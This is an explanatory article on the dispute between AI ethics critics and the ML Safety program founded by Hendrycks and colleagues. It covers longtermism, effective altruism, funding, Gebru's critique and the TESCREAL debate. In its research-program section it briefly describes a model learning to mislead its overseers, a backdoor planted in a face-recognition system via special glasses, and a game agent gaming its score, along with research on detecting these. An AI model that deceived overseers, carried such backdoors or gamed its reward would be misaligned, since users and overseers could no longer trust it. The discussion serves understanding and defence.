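# AI ethics and machine-learning critics who read ML Safety as existential-risk advocacy

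## What the ML Safety program is and what it is accused of

ML Safety is a research program in machine learning, in which computer systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Four researchers launched it in September 2021: Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt, one of his advisers there; Nicholas Carlini of Google; and John Schulman of OpenAI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) asked the field to work on four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the setting in which people use a system. It defined ML Safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events, often very damaging ones.

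Hendrycks later founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that continues the program through courses, competitions, newsletters and public campaigns. The capitalized term "ML Safety" refers only to this program, which is part of the older and much wider field of AI safety, concerned with preventing harm from AI.

Critics from AI ethics, and some academic machine-learning researchers, say that this program, or the field around it, presents a worry about human extinction as ordinary engineering. The dispute is hard to settle by reading alone, as the word "long-term" in the definition shows. An engineer will take it to mean a sensible planning horizon, while a reader who knows the moral philosophy called longtermism may take it as a sign of that philosophy's influence. The critics and the program's defenders disagree about which reading is right and whether it matters.

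### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, for example through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history written from inside the field, Burden et al. (2023) apply it to AI risks whose moral weight is at least comparable to that of human extinction. They expect such risks to come more from future systems than from present ones.

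Burden et al. describe nearly all thinking in the field before 2000 as extremely speculative. Its best-known early argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made such arguments more formal in the 2000s, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them a wide readership just as machine learning was becoming much more powerful. Burden et al. say the field then matured into a rigorous academic discipline. Many of the critics deny this and think the speculation remains, now surrounded by experiments and conference papers.

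Longtermism is a moral view that the philosopher William MacAskill named in 2017. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), he defined it as the belief that changing the distant future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". Its defenders argue that people matter equally whenever they live and that far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, so present actions that affect future people's chances deserve great weight. If humanity lasted for one percent of the billion or so years for which the Earth should stay habitable, there could be ten thousand future people for every person who has ever lived. On figures like these, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh a large benefit to people alive today.

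Critics often define longtermism more strongly than MacAskill did for that interview, where he used the phrase "a key priority". In its September 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, describes longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. In 2021, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves did defend roughly that position, which they called "strong longtermism". Anyone who calls a person a longtermist should say which version they mean.

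The leaders of the effective altruism movement define effective altruism, according to MacAskill's *Effective Altruism*, as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. Members look for problems that are large in scale, tractable (meaning that extra effort would help) and neglected. This test has led them to malaria nets, the treatment of farm animals, and AI. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, lists the creation of AI alignment research among five examples of what effective altruists have done. It justifies this work on the grounds that only a few thousand people work on keeping AI systems aligned with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making them more powerful. The largest funder of AI safety linked to the movement is the foundation Open Philanthropy, renamed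 Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Many people hold all three ideas, but a person can hold one without the others. A parent who expects dangerous AI within twenty years has reason to fear extinction without considering trillions of unborn people. An effective altruist may give every spare dollar to malaria nets and never think about AI. So a researcher's worry about extinction is not by itself evidence of longtermism, and an argument that applies to one of these groups may not apply to the others.

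### Two research communities

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at large, peer-reviewed annual conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Smaller workshops run alongside them, each lasting about a day and covering one theme. Workshop organizers choose the speakers and the review is lighter, so a new topic can often be presented there before the main conference has much room for it.

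The field also steers itself by benchmarks, which are shared tests that give every system a score. Once a benchmark catches on, hundreds of teams try to raise their score on it, so its designer has in effect chosen what they work on. Hendrycks knew this from experience. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Dan Hendrycks*, he contributed to MMLU and MATH, two widely used tests of language models, and to ImageNet-C, which tests whether image classifiers still work on degraded pictures. Prizes have a similar effect, as does free computing time, which academics badly need. CAIS uses nearly all of these channels. It runs workshops and competitions, publishes at the main conferences, and offers researchers in "ML safety" free use of 80 high-end processors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*.

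Companies routinely sponsor prizes and workshops, and any scientist who surveys open problems hopes that others will work on them. Influencing which problems a field treats as important is called agenda-setting, and the critics object to who was doing it here and for what purpose.

AI ethics here means research on harms that AI systems are already causing. These include surveillance, environmental damage, poor treatment of the workers who label training data, the concentration of power in the companies that own the systems, and bias in software used for hiring, lending and policing. The field's best-known venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018, and people often use the acronym for the whole community. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the community's roots to work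 on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. The AI safety community grew out of control theory and networks of people who set out to reduce existential risk. The two groups often had little contact before they began to argue.

Bristow and colleagues warn against dividing everyone into two camps, and they also object to the labels. "Near-term" is a poor label for discrimination, which will be around for a long time. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side because longtermism is also an ethical position. Limiting "safety" to extinction would exclude harms such as a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software. They do find real differences between the groups, and they think the deepest is about probability. People in AI safety tend to think that someone will eventually build AI agents that nobody can control, while the AI ethics researchers the paper describes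 thought this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Much of the anger follows from this disagreement. Someone who gives the danger almost no weight will see money spent on it as waste at best, and will naturally question the motives of the people spending it.

### From 2016 to 2026

In June 2016 six researchers, among them Steinhardt and Schulman, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper turned the general worry about AI accidents into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. *Effective altruism in depth* now cites it as one product of the effort to build the alignment field. The 2021 ML Safety paper, which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, took the same approach to a wider range of problems.

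In 2022 Hendrycks finished his doctorate and founded CAIS. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom The Conversation's *Longtermism* describes as a prominent financial backer of effective altruism. At the end of the month the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published an article in *Wired* attacking the movement's influence on AI research, and in December Hendrycks and others held an ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS. So researchers who had never heard of effective altruism were reading about its disgraced donor while the program was seeking their attention.

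In March 2023 a different organization, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and sharp criticism from AI ethics researchers, who thought it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. After that, nobody could reasonably say that CAIS was hiding its concern with extinction, so any argument that it hid this concern has to rest mainly on what Hendrycks and his colleagues wrote and did earlier.

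By 2026 CAIS had become larger and more political. In June, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced a new president and a new institute in Washington that will advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress on advanced AI. It also describes the center's work as "research and advocacy". In the autumn the center joined popular video creators in Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign for an international slowdown, and promised to deliver its signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. On November 18 the center published a statement accusing the AI company Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win investors and staff while racing to build dangerous systems. Later that week Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Hendrycks had called for a pause in training the most advanced models.

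Hendrycks has also turned on effective altruism. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay of September 9, Hendrycks (2026) argues that people with roots in the movement hold leading positions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that their utilitarian ethics (the view that only the total of wellbeing counts) could lead them to gamble with human survival for the sake of blissful machines. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction outright, but still calls their influence a "severe insider threat". AI ethics researchers had for years made a similar complaint about AI safety, that a small group with unusual moral beliefs is steering a technology that affects everyone. Hendrycks's fear of extinction has not weakened, and it is the reason for the attack. The essay shows that the program's founder is no ally of effective altruism now, but it is weak evidence about the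 founder's views in 2021, because people change their minds.

### The charge, in three claims

Critics charge that ML Safety is existential-risk advocacy presented as ordinary machine-learning research. AlgorithmWatch describes the general pattern under the heading "The Illusion of Neutrality". A research agenda built around extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but adopting it means prioritizing extinction over harms that are already happening and are harder to quantify. The critics' charge combines three separate accusations.

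One accusation is that Hendrycks and his co-authors played down their real motives when they addressed machine-learning researchers. The way to test this is to compare what they wrote for that audience with what they wrote around the same time for readers who already cared about existential risk. The critics need to show that readers came away with a false belief. A difference in emphasis would not be enough, since every grant applicant adjusts the emphasis.

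Another accusation is that donors with a stake in the conclusion paid for the work. This is worth investigating, since the World Economic Forum biography credits fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation with supporting Hendrycks's research. AlgorithmWatch, citing a 2023 tally, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, but that total is for the field, not for CAIS. It is much harder to establish whether the money changed what anyone studied or concluded than to show that it was received.

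The agenda-setting accusation is that the program drew money, students and official attention away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics say AI safety has "hijacked" the conversation, while some people in AI safety deny that there is any imbalance of resources. Growth in funding for safety research is not enough to prove the accusation. Critics also have to show that research on present harms lost resources or would otherwise have grown faster.

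Each of these accusations could be true without the others. Hendrycks and his colleagues could have been candid about their aims and still have crowded out other work, or they could have disguised their aims without affecting anyone. A self-interested donor can pay for a good experiment. Even if all three accusations were true, the research could still be sound, because whether a method detects faulty inputs doesn't depend on what its inventor hoped to prevent.

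### Whom the critics were aiming at

Most of the published criticism was aimed at something wider than ML Safety. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (July 2021) is about Bostrom's philosophy and the wealthy people who paid for its spread. It came out two months before the ML Safety paper, so it cannot be a response to the program. The philosopher Alice Crary also writes about a moral outlook. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023) treats longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, and in a June 2026 talk Crary returned to effective altruism as an example of how honest attempts to do good go wrong, this time with particular reference to the big AI companies. AlgorithmWatch criticizes longtermism, effective altruism and Silicon Valley, but says it takes long-term risks seriously.

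Every criticism therefore needs a label that names its target: ML Safety itself, AI safety at large, effective altruism and the longtermism that grew out of it, or the AI companies. Without the label, both critics and defenders can easily go wrong. An objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future people does not apply to a test of whether a car recognizes a damaged stop sign, unless someone shows that this reasoning is why the test exists. Showing that the test is good science does not answer a critic who objects to a foundation's influence over what universities study.

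The companies need a separate label because ethics critics and safety advocates no longer divide neatly over them. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 text against Anthropic, include Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team; Gary Marcus, a longtime skeptic about the abilities of language models; and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on superhuman AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that CAIS led the effort. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also describe a disagreement among safety advocates, some of whom want developers to stop advancing their systems while others want the most responsible developer to stay in front. A critic who accuses "AI safety"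 of serving the companies may be right about those who want a responsible developer to lead but wrong about those who want development to stop.

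## The program's case for its research

Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote their 2021 paper for people who build and test machine-learning systems. Most of it catalogues ways those systems fail and suggests experiments that might help. Their stated aim of making machine learning more beneficial would cover almost any useful engineering, so they concentrate on problems that they expect to worsen as systems become more capable, or that look likely to get harder within the decade for other reasons.

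This leaves out many ordinary errors. A classifier that confuses two breeds of dog will probably improve as companies build larger models, even if nobody works on safety. A system that has learned to mislead its overseers may get better at it as it grows more capable, so someone has to work on that problem deliberately. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a follow-up for researchers new to existential risk, also warns that naive safety work can backfire and recommends judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capability.

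### Four areas of research

Robustness means that a system keeps working in unusual conditions or when someone is trying to fool it. The paper's clearest example is the stop sign. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED board, and sometimes a driver should ignore one, such as when a traffic officer holds it upside down or it appears on a shirt, an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm. Each case is rare, but a fleet of cars will meet many of them, and a mistake can kill. Car makers had already trained models on petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of driving data without solving the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind will not be enough, and they ask for new tests built around strange events, including some that people find hard.

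They also criticize how their own field studied attacks. Most researchers assumed attackers could change an image only very slightly, within a fixed mathematical limit. Someone hiding malware from a detector or rotating a pirated picture to get it past a copyright filter has no reason to respect that limit. Carlini had co-written one of the best-known attacks of the standard kind, so this was partly self-criticism.

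Monitoring helps operators notice trouble in a system. In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Hendrycks (2021) describes a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. An attacker has secretly taught it to admit anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses. The system passes every ordinary test because no tester wears the glasses. Planting such a backdoor can be easy because companies collect training data from public websites, where an attacker may need to post only a few doctored images. Developers also build many products on a single model, so a backdoor in that model could spread widely.

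Researchers can study backdoor detection without waiting for a real attack. One group plants backdoors in models and another tries to find them, which shows how sensitive the detection methods are. Alarms for unusual inputs can be tested in a similar way. They have to catch nearly every real problem with few false alarms, because operators soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

Alignment concerns the goal that a system pursues. In a boat-racing video game, a program that learned by trial and error got a high score without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats. The score was a stand-in for racing well, but the program could raise it without racing well. Companies that train recommendation systems to maximize clicks or watch time have the same problem on a larger scale, because clicks can rise while users' wellbeing falls. Hendrycks and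 colleagues want researchers to find ways to represent values that are hard to measure, and to make whatever measure they choose harder to exploit. If the measure is itself a neural network that predicts human approval, a system trained to maximize it has an incentive to find inputs that fool it, which makes alignment partly a problem of robustness.

The remaining area deals with the setting in which people use a system. Hendrycks's October 2021 newsletter summary calls it "external safety", and the final version of the paper calls it "systemic safety". A well-behaved model can still do damage if intruders take over the ordinary software around it, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose using machine learning to detect intrusions and to find and repair flaws in code. More speculatively, they propose building forecasting tools for leaders in a crisis and testing them by having them predict historical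 events from earlier data. Their example is the Cold War, when nuclear weapons worked reliably but misunderstandings between governments still brought the world close to catastrophe several times.

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues treat risk as the product of three factors: how common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how much it harms those it reaches. Their example is a wet floor. A fan dries it sooner (external safety), a warning sign keeps people off it (monitoring), and a young adult is hurt less by a fall than an old person is (robustness). Alignment means that the system creates fewer hazards to begin with. Progress on any one factor lowers the total risk, and they expect no single method to be enough. In a later talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks said alignment was also worth having so that the system would still be safe if some of the controls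 failed.

Other researchers adopted the program's four areas in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). It contrasts them with the 2016 "Concrete Problems" paper, which dealt more directly with alignment and robustness. On that reading, the 2021 program broadened the meaning of safety to include monitoring and the wider system around a model.

### Why start early

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety research shouldn't wait until dangerous systems exist, because engineers can't add safety at the end. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, which found that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. They also point to the Internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without considering security, and which is still insecure after decades of patches.

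The 75% figure comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft and reached the paper through a 2012 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, while a company may replace a language model within a year, so the figure needs some care when applied to machine learning. The field's datasets, tests and working habits last longer than its models, and for those the Internet is probably a better comparison than aircraft.

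Proponents of the program also argue for haste because mistakes take time to find. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. If a proof can mislead experts for that long, a new safety method also needs years of scrutiny before anyone should rely on it, and nobody can rush that scrutiny once a dangerous system has arrived.

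Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the methods engineers use for ordinary software will not work for machine learning. An ordinary program consists of instructions that someone wrote, so another programmer can read them, test one part separately and correct a faulty line. A neural network consists of a huge set of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs looked right. Testers can try particular inputs, but they can't read the numbers as instructions or find a faulty line to correct. Larger networks also behave in unexpected ways. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew, though nobody had explicitly trained it to. After the release of another model, users found that adding the name of a video-game engine to their requests greatly improved the pictures it made. These discoveries are harmless, but the developers did not know in advance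 what their systems could do, and a later model might turn out to be able to write malicious code. Hendrycks and colleagues note that safety methods developed for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect a similar break with machine learning.

The program's last reason is competition. Boeing made unsafe design choices on its 737 MAX airliner to keep up with a rival, and it pressured inspectors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Aviation already had strict rules and professional inspectors, so the example suggests regulation alone may not withstand commercial pressure. Regulators also tend to act only after a disaster, and lobbying or fear of foreign competitors can stop them even then. Research helps by making safety cheaper, which gives companies less reason to skip safeguards. Regulators can also more easily require safeguards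 that already exist.

This argument has appeal well outside the AI safety community. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's May 2023 summary of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues begins with the two crashes. The institute has also published an article that uses the 737 MAX to argue that safety is "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on people, rules and company culture as well as machinery.

### How to recruit a third of the field

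About three weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks explained the thinking behind it to a different audience in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021). The newsletter, written mainly by the researcher Rohin Shah, went to people who already followed work on aligning advanced AI. Hendrycks wrote that more than a third of machine-learning researchers should be working on safety problems, and that the field should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. Hendrycks argued that machine-learning systems improve through a rapid accumulation of small advances, which takes thousands of people. Neither the effective altruism community nor "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could supply that many.

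Hendrycks did not expect to persuade the rest of the field with philosophical arguments about alignment. He planned to offer interesting problems and make sure that good work on them earned prestige. So he and his co-authors wrote for deep-learning researchers, who make up most of the field, even though many people in AI safety at the time preferred to study reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in small simulated worlds. They also left existential risk largely implicit, though in a 2022 post for effective altruists Hendrycks discussed many of the same research areas as ways to reduce it.

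Hendrycks gave two reasons for starting with existing risks. The first was that research devoted only to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, would not win over enough researchers in time. The second was that a field unwilling to take precautions against familiar dangers was even less likely to take them against unprecedented ones.

Hendrycks also gave a technical example, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which beginners learn machine learning. Researchers had long since solved it for normal digits, but no program handled unusual inputs reliably. A method that fixed this would be useful for reading checks today, and the same reliability would matter far more in a system powerful enough to do great harm when it failed. So a researcher could contribute to long-term safety while thinking only about today's failures.

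In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks warned readers who feared human extinction that their community would not grow if they ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people who worked on them. Hendrycks wrote that the community would have to welcome excellent researchers who "happen not to subscribe to effective altruism".

Hendrycks acted on the plan quickly. The same issue of the newsletter announced a new ML Safety Newsletter, which would cover experimental work and "be palatable to the broader machine learning research community". The announcement for the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* also used the four areas, so that a specialist in detecting unusual inputs, for example, could submit a paper without taking a position on superhuman AI.

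*Diary of a Doomer*, a look back at twelve years of arguments about AI risk, suggests that the forecast behind the strategy was only partly right. Its author was surprised at how few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, and thinks the field eventually did so because alignment methods made large language models more useful. That supports Hendrycks's doubts about philosophical persuasion but counts against the hope that interesting problems would attract researchers. This is one participant's recollection, and it concerns only alignment. Attacks on image classifiers, another of the program's topics, already had a large academic following in 2021.

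### What the paper says about fairness and ethics

Hendrycks and colleagues say little about research on fairness, privacy, policy and ethics. They describe a "large ecosystem" of work on the social consequences of machine learning and write that they "strongly support" it. They leave it out "for purposes of scope", which is a normal reason in a paper that already covers twelve problems.

Some concerns of AI ethics appear in the four areas. The authors want systems to learn values that include fairness and people getting what they deserve. They warn that advanced machine learning may sharply worsen inequality. They doubt that companies will choose goals in the public interest, citing invasions of users' privacy and cigarette companies' lies about health. They also suggest that tools for auditing the industry could become part of external safety. But none of the twelve problems is specifically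 about discrimination by systems already in use or the treatment of workers who label data.

In the section on external safety, they call policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment" and cite five publications in support. One, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, criticized the rush to build ever larger language models. Another, "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2021), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined influential papers and argued that research usually presented as neutral favors values such as performance and efficiency over the needs of society. A third is a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center that Bostrom directed.

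These citations show that Hendrycks and colleagues knew the AI ethics literature in 2021 and regarded it as relevant to safety, fourteen months before Gebru's *Wired* article attacking effective altruism's influence. The citations don't show much more, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss what either paper argues. A reader could also ask Birhane's question, whose values a technical agenda serves, about their agenda.

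### The argument for a broad coalition

The best argument for the program is that people can support it without agreeing about extinction. Doctors who use a model to read X-rays need to know when a case is beyond its ability. Largely the same research would help them and people who fear that a far more capable system will one day act with great confidence on a mistaken view of the world. The paper's appendix lists all twelve problems as relevant to present risks as well as future ones.

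Each member of such a coalition would gain something it could not easily get alone. AI ethics researchers have long wanted companies to prove that a system is fit for use before selling it, and they would gain thousands of engineers to develop the tests. Regulators would get standards they could enforce. Those who worry most about extinction would get a large profession already used to looking for rare and severe failures, with some standing to object when a company cut corners. None of them would first have to win the argument about probabilities, which may not end before the systems arrive.

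Disagreement among experts strengthens the case for a broad research program. When Hendrycks collected comments on drafts of the paper, well-informed researchers often gave opposite advice. Some thought certain alignment problems unimportant, while others thought the same ones the most critical. If experts can't agree on what matters, it would be reckless to rely entirely on one narrow agenda and the few people who believe in it. A large community with varied interests can drop a line of work that fails and move to another. The paper's appendix ends with the argument that, whichever problems turn out to matter most, success will depend on having a large and capable group of researchers.

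Hendrycks and his co-authors took civil engineering as their model. People ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because engineers treat safety as part of building one. They wanted machine learning to develop the same attitude, which a whole profession can't do if only people who share one view of the distant future work on safety.

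## AI ethics critics: donors and ideology set the agenda

Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted a broad coalition, which would have needed people like Timnit Gebru. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Gebru, a computer scientist, did foundational work on discrimination by AI systems and on ways to audit them. In 2016 she co-founded the nonprofit Black in AI. The 2021 ML Safety paper cites one of her papers. By the end of 2022, she had argued in *Wired* that the money behind AI safety was hurting the people she worked to protect.

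### How Gebru left Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. With the linguist Emily Bender and the doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what word is likely to come next. The title reflects their view that these programs string words together by probability, with no grasp of meaning. They warned that training used a great deal of energy and that companies were collecting more text than anyone could check, some of it racist. They also expected readers to imagine a mind behind the fluent sentences. In a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, they warned that programs designed to pass for human "bring risk of extreme harms". They thought AI carried serious risks but disagreed with the safety community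 about where the damage would come from.

Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a video call in late November 2020 in which a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru objected, and within days she had lost her job. Google said she had resigned, while her supporters called it "an act of retaliation". Google fired Mitchell early in 2021, and Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside the big companies.

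The episode is good evidence that an employer can decide what its researchers publish. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited an issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, extend the point to the whole field, arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications (Hendrix, 2024). But Google was protecting a commercial technology, and effective altruism was not involved. So Gebru's experience supports a complaint against technology companies more directly than one against the donors she wrote about two years later.

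### From donors to products

Gebru's 2022 *Wired* article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, begins with the donors' beliefs. Many effective altruists, she writes, concluded that the world's most pressing problem was to stop a future AGI from exterminating humanity. The movement's career service, 80,000 Hours, put technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list of recommended careers. According to Gebru, effective altruists also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they aimed to make it beneficial, which she likens to creating "a benevolent god rather than a devil".

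Gebru names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others among the extremely rich people who funded this work. Their money reached companies, think tanks, university research groups and student courses, and she argues that the funding shaped researchers' priorities.

Gebru then turns to OpenAI, which Musk, Thiel and other backers pledged $1 billion to found in 2015. Its mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. She dates the race to build ever larger language models from the company's release of GPT-3 in 2020. Former OpenAI executives then founded Anthropic as a safety company, mostly with money from donors linked to effective altruism, and Anthropic built large models too. In a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*,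 Gebru described a cycle in which people who fear somebody else's AGI found a company to build a safe one, and the next founders then fear that company.

The harm falls on people who had no say in the agenda. Gebru's article mentions hateful text, disinformation, and image generators that can produce child pornography. Meta had just taken down Galactica, a language model for scientists, after a three-day public demo in which researchers got it to write articles on the benefits of antisemitism. In the conversation with Torres, Gebru adds the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One of them told a reporter that five months of the work had left him in a mental state that cost him his family. She thinks longtermists can overlook such harms because they seem tiny next to a future of trillions of people. As an alternative, she offers Te Hiku Media, which builds language technology for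 te reo Māori under a data license meant to ensure that Māori benefit first.

The argument is strongest on the founding of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic did grow out of a fear of AGI, and they did speed up the development their founders feared. It is less clear whether the race would have happened without them. Google had published the technique behind modern language models in 2017 and had its own commercial reasons to use it. Meta, which built Galactica, has never presented itself as a safety company. Gebru also describes how OpenAI restricted the sharing of realistic faces made with its image generator, then dropped the restriction after newer startups such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic". Competition between companies explains the removal of that safeguard without any appeal to beliefs about the far future.

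Gebru's evidence linking donors to the movement is also uneven. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried put large sums into AI safety, but her evidence of Thiel's tie to the movement is a speech he gave at one of its conferences in 2013. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", which is some evidence of his opinions but little evidence of what he wanted from OpenAI.

A reader who replied to a copy of the article on an effective altruism website made the related objection that, although investors in AI have paid for safety research, it doesn't follow that the research serves their financial interests. The same reader thought effective altruists could best disprove Gebru's suspicion by working on the problems she raised, such as the exploitation of data workers and the concentration of power. Other replies were less constructive, including one that called such articles "bad-faith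 hit-pieces".

### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru's article didn't explain why anyone would want to build AGI. She and Torres tried to do so in "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024). Torres had spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, so the paper combines an insider's reading of the movement with an outsider's suspicion. According to Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they drew on the writings of leading figures in the push for AGI, journalists' investigations of who paid whom, and histories of eugenics.

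TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and the extropians of the early 1990s were their first organized movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves in the runaway process that I. J. Good described. Cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, train themselves to reason better.

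Torres explained in the *Truthdig* conversation that the word began as shorthand. Whenever the two writers introduced Nick Bostrom, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, anticipated the singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, had strong ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. They needed similar lists for other people in the paper.

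Gebru and Torres link AGI to eugenics through transhumanism. In the late nineteenth century Francis Galton and his followers proposed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One of their successors, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. As Torres describes the reasoning, if people could breed the best possible humans, they might as well go further and create something better than humans. Gebru and Torres call selective breeding the first wave of eugenics and date a second to the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other technologies made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. They see AGI as the latest version of the wish to create a superior being.

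Besides this ancestry, they report a preoccupation with IQ in these communities today and approving references to Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many scholars regard as scientific racism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the systems it builds harm marginalized groups as a result.

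AI ethics critics argue that the promise of an AI paradise and the fear of AI-caused extinction both come from belief in a godlike machine, so a company can build the machine and call the work safety. They say this label helps the company avoid answering for the harm its products already do.

The other part is an engineering argument that a system meant to do anything can't be adequately tested, because it has no specification. Engineers can test a bridge because somebody has specified what it must carry. Gebru and Torres therefore want companies to build systems with a narrow, well-defined job.

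The engineering argument is the better of the two and doesn't depend on any history of eugenics, but it needs narrowing. A hospital can test a general model on summarizing its patients' notes, but nobody can test every use the public will find for it. Hendrycks and his colleagues say something very close to this when they discuss GPT-3's unexpected arithmetic, and they call for research that would expose hidden abilities. Gebru and Torres respond that nobody should build such systems. Choosing between these responses depends on how good the tests could become and whether a ban could hold.

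### The quarrel over the acronym

Galton also devised regression and did much to develop correlation. An auditor who checks lending software for racial bias will probably use both statistical tools, and nobody supposes that the auditor shares Galton's aims. Descent from eugenics can't show that a present-day researcher is a eugenicist in any sense that matters. Gebru and Torres need their evidence about present attitudes to show that, and this evidence concerns particular people. A longtermist who cites Murray with approval reveals something about his own views, and perhaps about those of friends who don't object. Connecting him with a student who uses money from the same foundation to study why image classifiers fail would take further evidence.

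*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's article in the magazine *Asterisk*, grants that the acronym is useful for pointing out beliefs shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths AI could have prevented. An outsider may not notice that both believe human minds are not special, the future will soon become very strange, and our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who quarrel constantly but both believe in elections and free speech, which a visitor from the Middle Ages would find more striking than their quarrels. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

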